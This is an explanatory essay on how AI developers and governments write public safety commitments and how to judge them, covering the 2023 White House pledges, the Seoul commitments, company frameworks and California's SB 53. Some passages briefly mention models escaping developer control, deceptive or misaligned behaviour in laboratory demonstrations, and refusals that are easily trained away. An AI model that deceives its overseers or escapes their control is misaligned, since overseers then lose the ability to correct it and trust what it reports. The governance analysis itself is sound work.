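# Drafting and judging public safety commitments by AI developers and governments

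## What public AI safety commitments are and who makes them

A public AI safety commitment is a published statement by a company or government of what it will or will not do to limit dangers from AI. The dangers include AI systems that help people make biological weapons or break into computer networks, and systems that escape their developers' control. The promised measures range from testing a model before release to withholding it altogether.

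Most of these promises are voluntary. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a policy on severe AI risks in 2025, and found that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into legal requirements. Much of what outsiders can hold an AI developer to is therefore text that the developer wrote or agreed to sign.

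### What counts as a commitment

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure rival powers about its use of AI, defines a commitment as a pledge to carry out, or not carry out, an action in the future. A commitment therefore needs someone who makes it and an action they promise to take or avoid. It is public if outsiders can read its wording. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent President Trump a coalition letter urging him to release the voluntary framework for federal review of frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable ones of their time. The agencies and companies that use that framework may have made firm commitments, but outsiders cannot compare their conduct with the text until they can read it.

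A statement of values describes how things ought to be without saying who will do what. A recent example is the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles that came out of a meeting King Charles III held with AI leaders. One of them, according to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, is that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design". This describes a quality of the technology but names no company, action or date. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) presents the principles as human values and limits for judging choices, which is a reasonable aim but not a promise.

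Forecasts are easy to confuse with commitments because the two often appear together. The companies that signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) wrote that their approaches "may evolve in the future", which is a forecast that nothing they do could break. In the next sentence they committed to publishing updates that explain any such change and the reasons for it. Readers can check whether they kept this commitment by looking for the updates.

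A contract gives rights to the parties who sign it. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reports that during contract negotiations in February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, insisted that the US Defense Department not use Claude to govern autonomous weapons or to conduct mass surveillance of US citizens. Had the department accepted, Anthropic could have invoked the restriction against a named customer, whereas the same restriction published on a company's website has no counterparty.

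Finally, a law binds people who never agreed to it, but the boundary between laws and companies' own commitments has started to blur. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Each company still decides where to set the danger levels in its framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, quotes the bill alongside the companies' own policies.

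### Four kinds

The most detailed commitments are safety frameworks, which are companies' standing policies on severe AI risks. Their names vary by company. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It uses if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model shows capability X, we will do Y, or stop until Y is done". The level of capability or risk that triggers the promised action is called a threshold. In version 2.2, one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When a model reaches it, Anthropic must have a matching set of safeguards in place. A company drafts such a policy itself and can amend it without anyone else's agreement.

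In a brokered pledge, a government convenes several companies, they accept a common text, and the government announces the result. The Biden administration did this with seven AI companies on 21 July 2023.

Governments also make declarations to one another. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 followed a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio and colleagues quote its statement that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", which describes a problem without committing anyone to anything. The summit did produce one tangible result, a mandate for the scientific report that Bengio now chairs. Declarations of this sort are close to statements of values, and a reader has to pick out the sentences in which a government undertakes to act.

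Lastly, a government can make commitments about its own conduct, often by publishing instructions to its agencies. Klare reports that the Trump administration, in a national security memorandum of 6 June 2026, ordered testing and evaluation of AI systems across the national security agencies and banned the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against US citizens. The testing order adds a duty, but it is harder to judge the value of the ban because it does not cover surveillance that is both lawful and authorised.

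### The White House commitments of July 2023

The pledge of July 2023 deserves a closer look, since later texts borrowed from it heavily. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023):

1. Red-team their models, that is, attack them deliberately to find dangerous behaviour, using both internal and external testers. The areas to cover included biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, bias, and a model's capacity to copy itself.
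2. Work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Invest in protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) against hackers and insiders.
4. Give outsiders incentives, such as bounties, to find and report flaws.
5. Develop ways for users to tell when audio or images come from an AI system, such as watermarks.
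6. Publish reports on each significant new model's capabilities, limits and appropriate uses, including the safety evaluations conducted.
7. Prioritise research on risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI systems that help with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

The scope clause narrowed this list considerably. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the drafters gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Tim Fist, writing for the think tank CNAS (2023), pointed out that the commitments therefore did not cover any system no more capable than GPT-4. A company could keep releasing models at the level that had prompted the public worry without being obliged to red-team them.

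In September 2023 eight more companies signed and the White House changed the clause. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) describes the commitments as now covering models more powerful than the most advanced one the signing company had produced. This made a large difference for a company well behind the leaders, because the September wording covered a new model that beat the company's previous best but fell short of GPT-4, while the July wording did not. Read literally, the newer clause also has a gap. If a company keeps a very strong model in-house and releases a weaker one, the clause does not cover the release, even if it beats every rival on the market, because it is not more powerful than what the company has already produced.

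The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2023), published the day the commitments were announced, noted that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Wang and colleagues later observed that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish evidence.

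### From 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: The Biden administration announced the White House commitments. Eight companies joined the first seven in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.
- November 2023: Governments issued the Bletchley Declaration, which put the risks of the most capable systems on a shared diplomatic agenda.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies, among them Zhipu.ai of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France, and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds; four more companies have joined since.
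- 2023 to 2026: Company frameworks spread from the first in September 2023 to twelve in METR's count of December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, nine set capability thresholds and eight state conditions for halting development.
- September 2026: President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise of internal controls, outside audits and board oversight ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). On 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year.

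Companies that sign one commitment do not always sign the next. The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting in September 2026 but did not sign, though both companies had been among the first seven in 2023. The 2023 commitments outlasted Biden's presidency, and Wang and colleagues note that they survived the repeal of his executive order on AI.

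### Who reads them

Regulators look for wording they can build on and information they could not easily get themselves. The Seoul signatories agreed to share with their home governments, "as appropriate", details too sensitive to publish, so officials may see a fuller account than the public does.

Rival companies read these commitments to learn how far their competitors have bound themselves, because a company that delays a release to test it loses time to competitors that don't delay theirs. They may also want to copy a good threshold.

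Employees who work on safety need a written commitment they can show a manager when a launch date is close. In Seoul, the companies promised to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to carrying out their commitments. That promise is probably more useful to a safety team short of staff or computing time than any statement about values.

Customers mostly want to know whether a product suits their purpose, and a report on a model's limits helps them judge that. But a customer can also want fewer restrictions. The Defense Department objected so strongly to Anthropic's proposed limits on military use that Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts. The dispute went to federal court.

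Patell and Guest focus on other states as the audience for these commitments. A foreign government that expects the United States to gain overwhelming power from AI may be tempted to strike first, so it wants some reason to believe that an American pledge would hold once the United States had that power. Foreign governments may also not distinguish a company from its country. Patell and Guest cite Xiao's research on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which found that Chinese military researchers treated the company's capabilities as an extension of American state power. A company's framework can therefore reach foreign defence ministries even if its drafters did not have them in mind.

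### Why they publish

Reassurance is the motive that makers of safety commitments state most openly. The signatories of the 2026 Accord wrote that their steps would give companies, customers and the public confidence in the technology (quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Governments have a similar motive. When Biden presented the 2023 pledges, The Washington Times (2023) observed that his administration wanted to be seen acting on AI while officials and Congress were still debating rules. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the impression of significant action while a company changes nothing.

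Critics suspect that companies make voluntary commitments to keep legislators away, and some officials do treat these commitments as a substitute for rules. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the Accord's launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Yet the 2023 White House text describes the commitments as only a first step toward binding obligations, and the Accord's signatories conceded that codifying their measures might make sense over time. Companies may be more interested in shaping law than in preventing it. In July 2023, Nick Clegg of Meta said the commitments "create a model for other governments to follow", as quoted in FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. Companies have little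 reason to announce that they hope to avoid regulation, so outsiders mostly have to infer that motive from the timing and terms of the commitments.

Companies also publish commitments so that they can coordinate. If several of them accept the same testing duty, each loses less ground to competitors by carrying it out. Google's Kent Walker described the 2023 pledge as a milestone in bringing the industry together, and the Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Wang and colleagues see advantages in voluntary measures, because companies can try different methods and use one approach across several legal systems. But they also think a measure that depends on all companies acting together is less likely to succeed when any company is free not to join.

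A public commitment can also help a company discipline itself. If it sets a threshold before building the dangerous model, it decides without a finished product waiting for release. Publishing the threshold makes a later retreat more embarrassing. Scholars of international relations call this "tying hands": the promisor arranges to suffer a penalty if it breaks its word but none if it keeps it. Patell and Guest, who apply the idea to states, warn that it works only when the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the promise, and that the people who made the promise may no longer be in charge when it has to be kept. Both problems seem likely to arise in companies too.

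### Three questions to ask of any text

Is the commitment meaningful, in that some plausible conduct would break it? Was it kept? Could it have been stronger, given what the parties knew and would have accepted at the time?

A good answer to one of these questions can hide a bad answer to another. The 2023 signatories promised to "work toward" sharing information, and a company could claim to have done so by joining a single industry forum, so knowing that it complied would tell us little. Wang and colleagues found no clear way to decide whether a company had fulfilled the eight commitments, so they had to break them into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score anyone. Even a demanding promise may only describe what the company was going to do anyway, so compliance (the signatory did what it promised) is separate from effect (something happened that otherwise would not have).

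Judging whether the parties could have agreed to stronger text requires evidence of what they would have signed, which is usually scarce. The 2023 scope clause provides a little. Seven companies accepted a narrow wording in July, and by September the White House had a wider version listing fifteen companies. The wider wording may have been achievable in July, or it may have become achievable only because most of the newcomers were so far behind the frontier that the July clause would have required almost nothing of them.

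## Writing a commitment that can be checked

METR quotes a commitment from Amazon's safety framework that when evaluations show an Amazon frontier model has crossed a critical threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". The commitment uses the word "will" and specifies who must act, what triggers the duty and what they must do, but it leaves open which safeguards are appropriate and how soon they must be in place. If the team added one weak filter a year after a model crossed the threshold, nobody outside the company could use this sentence to show that Amazon had broken its word.

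An outsider can check a clause fully only if its drafters have settled eight things.

| Element | What it settles | What an outsider cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who has to act | Whose failure it was |
| Trigger | The event that starts the duty | Whether the duty ever arose |
| Act | What the actor has to do | Whether a given step counts |
| Standard | How much, or how well | Whether a token effort is enough |
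| Deadline | By when | Whether inaction is a breach or a delay |
| Evidence | What the promisor will publish | Whether anything happened at all |
| Consequence | What follows if the act fails or never happens | Whether the company may carry on regardless |
| Exit | When the promise ends or gives way | Whether a departure is a breach or a permitted exception |

It is easy to miss when a commitment doesn't say who makes a decision. Meta wrote that it would stop development if a model "is assessed to have reached the critical risk threshold" and the risk could not be mitigated. Because "is assessed" is passive, the commitment doesn't say who must assess the model, and if nobody does, Meta never has to stop. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI companies revise their safety frameworks, records a similar case in which a revision replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance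 function".

Standards often depend on a baseline. One of OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons is whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Since that year is fixed, a new model can't pass as harmless just because rivals have released something similar. Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research also used to have dates. A model would cross it by "substantially accelerating" progress from 2020–2024 rates, for example by doubling them. As Zhu found, the next version refers only to "historical rates", so readers no longer know which years to compare with.

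A clause that requires no evidence of compliance can hurt an honest company as well as help a careless one. If a developer promises to test its models for dangerous capabilities and does so thoroughly but publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell it apart from a developer that skipped the tests.

An exit clause causes trouble when nobody is responsible for declaring that its condition has been met. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September version of the pledge, also lapses once regulations cover the same issues, and California now has a law that covers some of them. A signatory could argue that the pledge has partly lapsed, and a critic could argue that a state law doesn't count, but the text provides no way to settle the dispute.

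### How firmly a verb binds

Drafters can settle all eight elements and still weaken a clause by choosing a softer verb. Zhu ranks the usual verbs on four rungs, from firmest to weakest:

1. "must", "will", "commit to", and present-tense statements of practice such as "we test every model before release"
2. "intend to", "aim to", "expect to"
3. "may", "could", "consider"
4. "recommend", "encourage"

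A clause's place on this ladder is its obligation strength. Only the top rung gives an outsider a clear breach to look for. A company that "aims to" finish a security upgrade by June but finishes it in December hasn't clearly breached the clause, because it committed only to aiming for June. A clause on the third rung can't be breached at all, because a company that says it "may" run a test is free not to run it. Zhu puts present-tense statements on the top rung because policy documents use them for standing rules. That seems right, but a company under pressure could claim it was only describing what it did at the time of writing, so "will" is safer.

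Commitments often combine strong and weak verbs in one sentence. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company has since revised, covers the point at which a model can do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic makes a firm commitment that it "will test for this checkpoint", but says only that it will "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" a higher security standard by the time a model reaches it. Both "aim to" and "close to" weaken the second commitment. xAI's framework, as METR quotes it, outlines quantitative thresholds and metrics that the company "may utilize", which doesn't oblige the company to use them.

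Discretionary language, meaning words that let the promisor decide whether a duty applies, can undo a commitment even when its verb is strong. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced at Seoul. It qualifies the duty to assess risks before and during training, the duty to consider evaluation results, the role of home governments in defining thresholds, and the sharing of sensitive details with trusted outsiders. In each case the company decides what is appropriate, so it can do nothing and say that nothing was needed. The phrase does have honest uses. A full risk assessment before training a model much weaker than the last would waste effort, and "as appropriate" is a quick way to avoid promising one, though a drafter with more time could name that exception instead.

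The words that introduce a list affect whether its items are binding. Zhu treats a list that opens with "including" as part of the rule, since even an incomplete list guarantees every item on it. A list that opens with "for example" or "such as" only illustrates the rule, so the promisor can drop an item without changing the duty. Both kinds appear in the first paragraph of the Seoul commitments. Companies will assess risks across a model's life, "including before deploying" it, so a company that assessed nothing before release would break the promise. They should also consider evaluations, "such as by independent third-party evaluators", so a company could use some other evaluator or, because "as appropriate" appears next to that phrase, none.

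Diplomats argue over word choice for similar reasons. In 1994 Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom signed the Budapest Memorandum on Security Assurances with Ukraine, which agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on its soil. By the usual account, American officials insisted on "assurances" in the English text because they used "guarantees" for promises of military defence, like those between NATO members, and did not mean to make one. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, it broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders, but the United States and the United Kingdom had not promised to defend those borders by force.

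### Obligation, precision and delegation

How binding a text is depends on more than its verbs and nouns. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) compares international agreements along three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given third parties, such as courts, to interpret and apply the rules and settle disputes.

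An agreement can be high on one dimension and low on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority to anyone. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise and explicitly not binding. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade", which is vague, but it is law, and the courts have built up precedent on what the phrase covers. Abbott and colleagues keep all three dimensions separate from how demanding a rule is and whether anyone obeys it.

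The verb in a commitment shows how strongly it is worded, but not whether it is legally binding. A company can write "we will" in a blog post, and a legislature can write "may" in a statute.

Three AI clauses show how the scheme works. The first is the companies' promise at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. The second is Anthropic's retesting rule from version 2.2, which requires a full assessment once a model is "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. Anthropic defined that as either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better methods) or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. The third is the duty in California's Senate Bill 53 to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

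| Clause | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul pause clause | Low in law, though "commit not to" is a firm verb | Low: each company defines its own thresholds | None: each company assesses its own risks |
| Anthropic's retesting rule | Low in law when published, though "will" is firm | High: a multiple and a number of months | None outside the company |
| California's framework duty | High: "shall", in a statute | High for publishing, low for the thresholds themselves | High: courts can interpret and apply it |

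Because the California clause requires a company to comply with its own framework, every "will" in that framework can become a legal duty, while every "may" remains optional. This gives the company's lawyers a new reason to replace "will" with weaker wording.

A text that scores low on legal obligation can still be useful. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway gathered more than three thousand US agreements that create no duties under international law. They argue that these agreements often work much as binding ones do, through reciprocity and reputation. But a promise that depends on reputation needs wording clear enough for others to notice a breach, so precision may matter more when no court is involved.

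### If-then commitments and the Seoul pause clause

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explains their appeal in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). People who think a dangerous capability is imminent and people who think it will never arrive can accept the same text, because the second group expects to have to do little beyond testing. A company that expects its models to reach the capability in two years can also plan to have the safeguards ready by then.

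In the Seoul pause clause, each company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep a risk below its own threshold. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), put this promise near the top, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, welcomed the companies' agreement to set out "red lines".

The commitment names a clear act and uses the strongest kind of verb, but a company has to make three judgments before the duty to stop applies.

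The first is where to put the threshold. Each company sets its own, with input from "trusted actors" that include its home government "as appropriate". It should explain how it chose the threshold and give examples of intolerable situations, so readers can at least criticise the choice. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) reports that 27 nations agreed at the end of the same summit to develop shared thresholds, which would take some of this choice away from the companies. Until shared thresholds exist and companies adopt them, a developer can set its own so high that no model will ever reach it, and so comply with the pause clause without ever pausing.

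The company also does the measuring. The drafters added that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but they didn't say who should be able to do so.

Finally, the company decides what the measurements mean. The signatories promised to set out processes under which they would continue only if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. When a signatory releases a model, an outsider can infer only that the company judged the risk low enough. To prove a breach, the outsider would probably need an internal document showing that the company had concluded otherwise.

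Drafters could have specified much more. Karnofsky describes a trigger, which he calls a tripwire, for AI help with weapons of mass destruction. His example assumes a user with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A model reaches this tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. From then on, the developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that can't meet those conditions should not deploy or even store the model.

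Under the version of Google DeepMind's framework that Karnofsky reviewed, the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols" if a model reached a warning level before mitigations were ready. An outsider who saw no pause could not call that a breach, because the company might have implemented additional protocols instead.

A precise trigger still needs a test, and the ideal one is impossible. It would give novices a model and basic equipment, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Karnofsky describes several cheaper substitutes:

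- Volunteers attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that cannot spread between people.
- A human expert plays the part of a future AI model and advises novices over chat. The transcripts reveal where advice helps most, and researchers turn those moments into quick automated tests.
- Researchers ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, the most common method when Karnofsky wrote.

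The question tests are more informative when a model does badly. Answering questions is easier than guiding someone through a weapons project, so a model that fails at the first is unlikely to manage the second. A model that does well may have memorised the answers or may fail at practical advice, so the tests can't show that a strong model is dangerous, and strong models are now the ones developers and governments need to judge. METR's 2025 survey of frameworks quotes OpenAI's finding that versions of its deep research system without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

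For this reason, Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that the duty starts when tests suggest a model is near the tripwire, before there is proof that it has crossed. He also thinks early voluntary commitments can include an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a rival that follows no such rules is close to building more capable models. The clause is understandable, but the company itself would judge how close its rival is, and it would have a strong incentive to conclude that the rival is close.

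### Rewriting one sentence in five steps

Safety commitments often include promises like "We will involve independent experts where appropriate." Nothing a company would plausibly do could break this promise. A company that consulted nobody could say that no occasion was appropriate, and one that chatted informally with a friendly professor could say that it had involved an expert. Five changes would let an outsider judge whether the company had kept its promise. The numbers below are only illustrations.

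1. Replace "where appropriate" with an event that outsiders can see: "before any new general-purpose model goes on sale or into public use". The company loses the freedom to skip outside review when a launch is running late. It also has to pay for reviews of minor models, unless it can find a narrower trigger that is just as visible.

2. Replace "involve" with an act and a minimum amount of it: two organisations will test the model for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, with its safeguards switched off, for at least 20 working days. This adds about a month to the launch schedule. It also puts an unprotected version of the model in other people's hands, which is a security risk in its own right.

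3. Define "independent". Neither organisation may be one the company part-owns, or one that received more than a tenth of its income from the company in the past year. Few organisations can do this kind of testing, so the company may have to drop a partner that knows its systems well and wait for one that doesn't.

4. Promise evidence by a date. On the day of release, the company will publish the testers' names, the dates of their access and their own summaries, from which only the testers may cut hazardous details. The company gives up control of the story on the day it cares most about publicity, and rivals and lawyers will read the summaries too.

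5. Add a consequence and an exit. If either organisation has not finished, the company will not release the model, unless its board first publishes which part of the promise it is setting aside and why. This costs the most in a race, because a rival's launch no longer justifies a quiet exception, and named directors have to defend a public one.

The finished clause would read:

> Before any new general-purpose model goes on sale or into public use, we will give two outside organisations at least 20 working days to test whether it can help with biological weapons and cyberattacks when its safeguards are switched off. We will own no part of either organisation, and neither will have received more than a tenth of its income from us in the past year. On the day of release we will publish their names, the dates of their access and their own summaries. Only they may remove hazardous details from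 those summaries. If either has not finished, we will not release the model until our board has published which part of this promise it is setting aside, and why.

On release day, anyone can check for two names, two sets of dates and two summaries, or else a notice from the board. If none of these is there, the company has broken its promise. Apart from the company, only the testers know whether it switched the safeguards off and gave them the model it later released, so their summaries should cover both points. The clause also doesn't oblige the company to act on what the testers find, which would require a separate if-then commitment.

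A company that will accept only one of the five changes should probably accept the fourth, because once names, dates and findings are public, readers can judge the company's conduct even if its promise is vague.

### The argument over precision and flexibility

Companies have serious reasons to write commitments loosely. One is that a precise list of risks could commit a company to guarding against the wrong ones. Karnofsky concedes that the most important dangers may not be those that get attention today. Anthropic wrote that it left highly persuasive AI out of version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy because nobody yet understood the capability well enough.

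Another reason for using qualitative thresholds is that measurement is immature. Microsoft defends its own, in a passage METR quotes, by saying they offer "important flexibility" while understanding of frontier risk is still developing. A company that ties a commitment to a number may find a year later that the number measures little of interest, and Anthropic found even its own carefully written thresholds more ambiguous than it had expected. A precise rule can also be weaker than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues give the example that a speed limit of 55 miles an hour doesn't slow drivers who would normally do 50, while a sign that reads "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40.

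Economists make this argument more generally. They call a contract incomplete when the parties leave gaps to fill later, because they can't foresee every case or because writing a term for each would be impractical. On this view, loose wording can be a sensible response to uncertainty. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) found that states, firms and activists often prefer softer commitments to precise and binding ones. Several people praised the Seoul commitments on similar grounds. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, for instance, liked their "flexibility to allow for change as the landscape evolves".

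I think the dispute turns on who fills the gaps.

The Sherman Act can be vague because courts decide what it means. The founders of the European Economic Community wrote their competition rules in a similar way. They banned price-fixing by name because they could foresee it, and left a European court to apply a general standard to whatever they couldn't foresee. Abbott and colleagues point out that where no such body exists, the parties usually interpret vague rules for themselves. A company that writes its own framework and judges its own compliance is in that position, so it also decides what the framework requires in cases the text leaves open.

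Vague wording also tends to postpone a dispute rather than prevent it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a clause written in 2020 that would pause AI development if a system showed "what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior". It argues that models have since done this or nearly done it, so companies should pause. A company could answer that the clause was never meant to cover contrived laboratory demonstrations. Both readings fit the wording, and without an outside judge the company decides which one applies.

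Drafters can answer much of the case for flexibility by making the procedure precise and leaving the technical content open. Anthropic did this in version 2.2. It did not yet know which safeguards its highest thresholds would need, so it promised to describe them "at minimum before training or deploying any model that reaches that threshold". It had no good measure of how much fine-tuning improves a model, so it used six months of calendar time, which is crude but easy to check. It also promised to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Under that rule, poor measurement leads to more caution, and the company may have to pay for expensive safeguards on a harmless model.

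The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach. Signatories choose their own risk tiers, but the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Signatories must also assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. A scheduled review makes it less risky for a company to commit to a precise number, because the company knows when it can next correct a mistake.

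A commitment can also state the grounds for its exceptions. The Seoul companies may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. The companies decide for themselves whether an exception applies, but they have to claim one of these two reasons, and a critic can dispute it. Many arms control treaties similarly let a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Abbott and colleagues call this clause self-judging, but note that its drafters included it to put some limit on what states might otherwise have treated as an unconditional right to leave.

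A company can follow a precisely written procedure and still choose tests too weak to find problems. It can run those tests on schedule, publish them on the promised day and give a reason for every exception. Better drafting can't fully fix this, because catching a bad test requires someone outside the company with the expertise to recognise it and the authority to reject it. The auditors whom the signatories of the 2026 White House Accord agreed to hire could do this, if their contracts let them judge the tests as well as confirm that the company ran them.

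## What gives a published promise force

A company can publish a clear clause and break it a week later. Game theorists call statements that take no effort or sacrifice to make "cheap talk". A speaker can make such a statement whether or not they mean it, so a listener learns little from hearing it. Patell and Guest give private diplomatic assurances as the standard example. A safety framework takes more work to produce, but that work is poor evidence of whether the company will follow the framework when a launch date is close, which is what readers mostly want to know.

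A promise deserves more trust if whoever makes it sacrifices something in advance, faces a penalty for breaking it, lets an outside party check compliance, or gives up the means of breaking it.

### Costly signals

A costly signal makes a promise more believable because the promisor gives something up or stands to lose something. Patell and Guest sort these signals by when the promisor bears the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost. Their paper is about states, so the company examples below are only illustrations.

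| Kind of cost | When the promisor pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | A company's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building a secure data centre before any model needs one |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Paying outside testers every year under a fixed contract |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a breach brings the cost | Accepting a fine for breaking the promise |
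| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, keeping the promise recovers the cost | Putting money in escrow and forfeiting it after a breach |

Sunk and installment costs can fail to distinguish sincere promises from insincere ones. Suppose a company gains B when others believe its promise and could gain a further G by breaking it later. A sincere company will accept a cost c in advance if B is greater than c. An insincere one expects B + G, so it will accept any cost the sincere company would. Patell and Guest reach this conclusion about a state that expects AI to give it overwhelming power, since an aggressive state has even more reason than a restrained one to calm its rivals until it is ready.

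I think the argument is weaker for companies. A secure data centre is of some use to a developer that plans to guard its models, but mostly a waste of money for one that plans to cut corners. Its net cost is therefore lower for the sincere developer, so paying for one gives outsiders some evidence of sincerity.

A penalty for breach works by giving an insincere company a reason to keep its promise. If outsiders catch a breach with probability q and impose a penalty P, the company does better by keeping its word when q × P is greater than G, its gain from the breach. By this arithmetic, a one-in-ten chance of a $10 million penalty deters no more than a certain penalty of $1 million, so better checking can deter as much as a much larger fine.

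The gain from breaking the promise may also grow after the company makes it. States face a version of this problem that Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, in which sums that seem large today could look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Escrow doesn't depend on anyone being willing to punish the promisor later, but the deposit would still have to outweigh the gain from a breach, and governments have little experience with such arrangements.

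### Giving up the means of breaking a promise

A foreclosure guarantee makes the forbidden act very difficult or impossible. Patell and Guest describe two types for AI. A developer could ensure that its systems lack a dangerous capability, such as designing new weapons, or that they refuse to use it even when their operator asks.

Neither is easy to provide. Dangerous abilities may develop along with general ability, so the developer would have to suppress them deliberately, and developers don't yet know how to make a model refuse reliably. The outsider's task is even harder. Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train its refusals away, so an inspection proves little unless the inspector knows that nobody has altered the model since. The inspector would also need to rule out a second, secret system, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a country.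 A model that refuses to help with weapons might also help build a successor without that restriction.

Patell and Guest discuss chips that could enforce limits on the AI systems running on them, but the technology may take several years to develop. Until then, companies can offer only partial versions of such enforcement. For instance, a company that deletes every copy of a model can't later release it, though it can train another.

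### What the laws make enforceable

Legislators have mostly relied on penalties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed.

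The act also makes three other things enforceable:

- A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act does not require notice beforehand, so a company could loosen a rule on 1 June, release a model under the looser rule on 10 June and explain itself at the end of the month.
- A company may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, about how it manages that risk, or about its compliance with its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.
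- A company must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must regularly send it summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its own models internally. These reports are exempt from public records requests, so officials will know more than outside readers do.

The maximum penalty of $1 million is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company that the framework duty covers, though a court might find several violations in a single launch. Late amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

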